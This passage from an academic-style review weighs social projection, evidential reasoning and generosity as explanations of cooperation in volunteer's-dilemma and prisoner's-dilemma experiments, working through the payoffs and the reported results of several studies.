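If the students had behaved as co-action equilibrium predicts, it would have been hard to tell why, because the predicted bias also maximises the class's expected total winnings. Students who wanted the class to do well as a group would choose it too. Berger notes that Roemer's Kantian equilibrium and team reasoning, in which players ask what would be best for the team, make the same prediction. He doesn't claim to have refuted either theory, since their supporters hadn't offered them as explanations of games like this one.

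### A dilemma between two people

The volunteer's dilemma has only two players, and its best common strategy is much easier to find. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) used a version with imaginary electric shocks. A volunteer gets one shock whatever the other person does. Someone who doesn't volunteer gets no shock if the other person volunteers, and two if neither does.

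With linked biases and independent devices, a person who volunteers with probability p expects p + 2(1 − p)² shocks. This is lowest, at 0.875, when p = 0.75. With linked actions, both people should always volunteer, because one shock each is better than two. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each volunteers half of the time. The three assumptions therefore predict different rates of volunteering.

In the first study, 250 students at a Swiss university made one choice for the person closest to them and another for a distant acquaintance. For the closest person, 87 per cent volunteered (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 91), and for the acquaintance, 68 per cent did (62 to 73). Neither result fits any of the three predictions. The results could reflect a mixture of people who reason in different ways, but the large effect of closeness also suggests generosity. Krueger and colleagues derive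 the 75 per cent from a model of two people who each care as much about the other's payoff as about their own.

The second study, with 703 participants, asked people how many times out of 100 they would volunteer and how often they expected the other person to. This comes closer to asking for a bias. Among those who imagined shocks, 59 per cent said they would always volunteer for the closest person. That would be the best choice if their actions were linked, but also if they felt that one ought to help someone close. Those who imagined pleasant stimulation instead said they would volunteer for the closest person 73 per cent of the time on average. This is close to 75 per cent, but we can't conclude from an average that individuals chose the best common bias, since it may combine people who would always volunteer with people who would rarely do so.

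### Cooperation with and without mixing

In their 2018 Potsdam experiment, Heuer and Orland directly compared people who could randomise with people who couldn't. Each of the 97 students played a prisoner's dilemma with each of ten anonymous others and made all their decisions at once. Forty-eight had to choose the same action for all ten games. The other 49 chose how many games to cooperate in, and a computer put their choices in random order.

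In Heuer and Orland's experiment, students who had the option of mixing cooperated 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who didn't. Allowing for differences in what the students expected of others reduced the gap to about 12 percentage points, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Heuer and Orland had expected the option to increase cooperation, because people who were willing to cooperate but afraid of exploitation could cooperate part of the time.

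In the running example, linked players with private coins would also cooperate less if they could mix, since their best bias would fall from 1 to 0.8. But with the Potsdam payoffs, linked players should always cooperate, whether or not they can mix. Each player got 75 cents if both cooperated and 30 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 cents and the cooperator got 25, for a total of 110 cents, less than the 150 cents from mutual cooperation. Selfish players who see no link should always defect.

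Most of the students who could mix did so. A partial link is an unlikely explanation. For a student who thinks that unlinked players cooperate half of the time, mixing is best with these payoffs only if the student puts the probability of a link between about 13 and 16 per cent. The student should never cooperate below that range and always cooperate above it.

Cooperating also cost a student only 5 or 10 cents per game and gave the other player an extra 50 or 55 cents. Someone who valued another student's money more than a fifth as much as their own would therefore always cooperate, even without projecting. This kind of generosity doesn't explain the intermediate choices either, which look more like attempts to match what others would do. The correlation between how much students cooperated and how much they expected others to cooperate was 0.40 among those who could mix, compared with 0.14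 (not significant) among those who couldn't.

A reviewer suggested to Heuer and Orland that people have a preferred rate of cooperation and, when they can't mix, cooperate fully if that rate is above some threshold. Many people with a preferred rate of 60 per cent would then always cooperate when forced to choose, which could explain the higher cooperation rate in the group that couldn't mix. Testing this would require observing the same people with and without the option of mixing.

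### Separating projection from other motives

*Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* reports three studies, described by its authors as illustrative, that used a modified prisoner's dilemma to test projection against rival explanations. The paper concludes that only projection fitted the data. Because its hypothesis concerns linked actions, the studies can support projection as a reason for cooperating without supporting a bias of 0.8, and they don't directly conflict with the results in Vienna.

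Defenders also argue, in *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation*, that projection correctly predicts how cooperation changes with the payoffs. The increase that Charness and colleagues found is an example. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation lowers the probability of a match at which cooperating becomes worthwhile. But it also reduces what a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator and increases what the other player gains, so generous people should also cooperate more. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of payoffs with 1,993 participants, but concentrated on games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Co-action equilibrium predicts full cooperation in these games whatever the payoffs, so these games don't test its prediction about mixing.

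Similarity raises the same difficulty. Koch, Dorrough and colleagues (2020), in *The ABC of society*, had 583 members of 30 American social groups play for money with one member of each group, knowing only the other person's group. People cooperated more with groups they saw as similar to their own in socioeconomic success and in political and social beliefs. They may have expected similar people to choose as they did, but they may also have liked those people more.

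A better way to separate projection from generosity is to tell players what the other has done. Projection then gives them no reason to cooperate, because there is nothing left to predict, but generous players may still want to. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami point out that people defect more often when they know that the other player has cooperated. Evidential reasoning explains this, but a general desire to cooperate doesn't. However, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games Predicts Behavior in Incentive-Matched Binary Dilemmas*, studied people who moved after others had chosen. Those who cooperated in one kind of game tended to cooperate in the other, which suggests a stable willingness to cooperate that doesn't depend on projection. Both motives may well affect choices in ordinary experiments, where players don't know what the other has done.

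### Where people's expectations come from

Cooperators expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. This could mean that people base their expectations on their own choices, or that they choose to match what they already expect. The volunteer's dilemma helps separate these explanations, because a selfish person who expects the other to volunteer should not volunteer. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless found that people who were more willing to volunteer expected more volunteering from others, even from distant acquaintances.

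In their third study, they told 296 people that the other person had either an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of volunteering. People were about 23 percentage points less willing to volunteer when the chance was 80 per cent. Matching would have made them more willing, so the expectation had the opposite effect when the experimenters supplied it. This supports the view that in the earlier study, people's own inclinations shaped their expectations.

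But even if they did, it doesn't follow that people choose evidentially. Someone can decide to volunteer out of kindness and then assume that others are just as kind. Krueger and colleagues reply that if one's own choice is good evidence about other people, it would be unreasonable to ignore it when choosing. They deny that this involves any magical belief in influencing others. They defend evidential reasoning as a way to decide, but don't show that people decide that way. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami consider evidential reasoning an automatic rule of thumb, not a valid inference, so they don't need the normative argument.

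Wishful thinking could also make people expect others to be like them. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, accept that such projection can be rational but argue that it also serves people's goals. In experiments by Toma and colleagues, people attributed their own traits to a partner when a joint task was likely to succeed, but not when it was likely to fail. In another study, people did so only when told that their own traits, not their partner's, would be responsible for the success. These experiments measured beliefs about personality rather than about choices in a dilemma, but they suggest that someone who hopes for mutual cooperation may come to believe that the other player's choice is linked to their own because they would like it to be.

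The election surveys that al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite as evidence of projection have the same weakness. In 1980, 87 per cent of Democratic voters expected Carter to win and 80 per cent of Republican voters expected Reagan to. Voters may have taken their own preference as a sign of how others would vote, or they may have expected the result they wanted.

Projection must also be strong enough to justify cooperating. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami report figures in which cooperators put the probability that others will cooperate between 0.6 and 0.7, and defectors put the probability that others will defect in the same range. Suppose a player expects the other player to match its action with probability 0.7, whichever action it takes. With al-Nowaihi and Dhami's payoffs, cooperating is worth 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 and defecting is worth 4 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.8, so an evidential player should defect. The same is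 true in the running example, where cooperating would be worth 2.8 and defecting 3.7. Cooperating would be the better choice only with the Potsdam payoffs, for which a match probability of 57 per cent is enough.

These figures compare the beliefs of different people, but evidential reasoning depends on what one person would expect after each of two choices. Someone who cooperates and expects 70 per cent of others to do so might have expected 65 per cent if they had defected, or 10 per cent. To measure this correlation within a single player, experimenters would have to ask each participant for both expectations before the choice. To test linked biases, they would also need to ask what participants expect of others at several values of p, in a game where randomising is advantageous.
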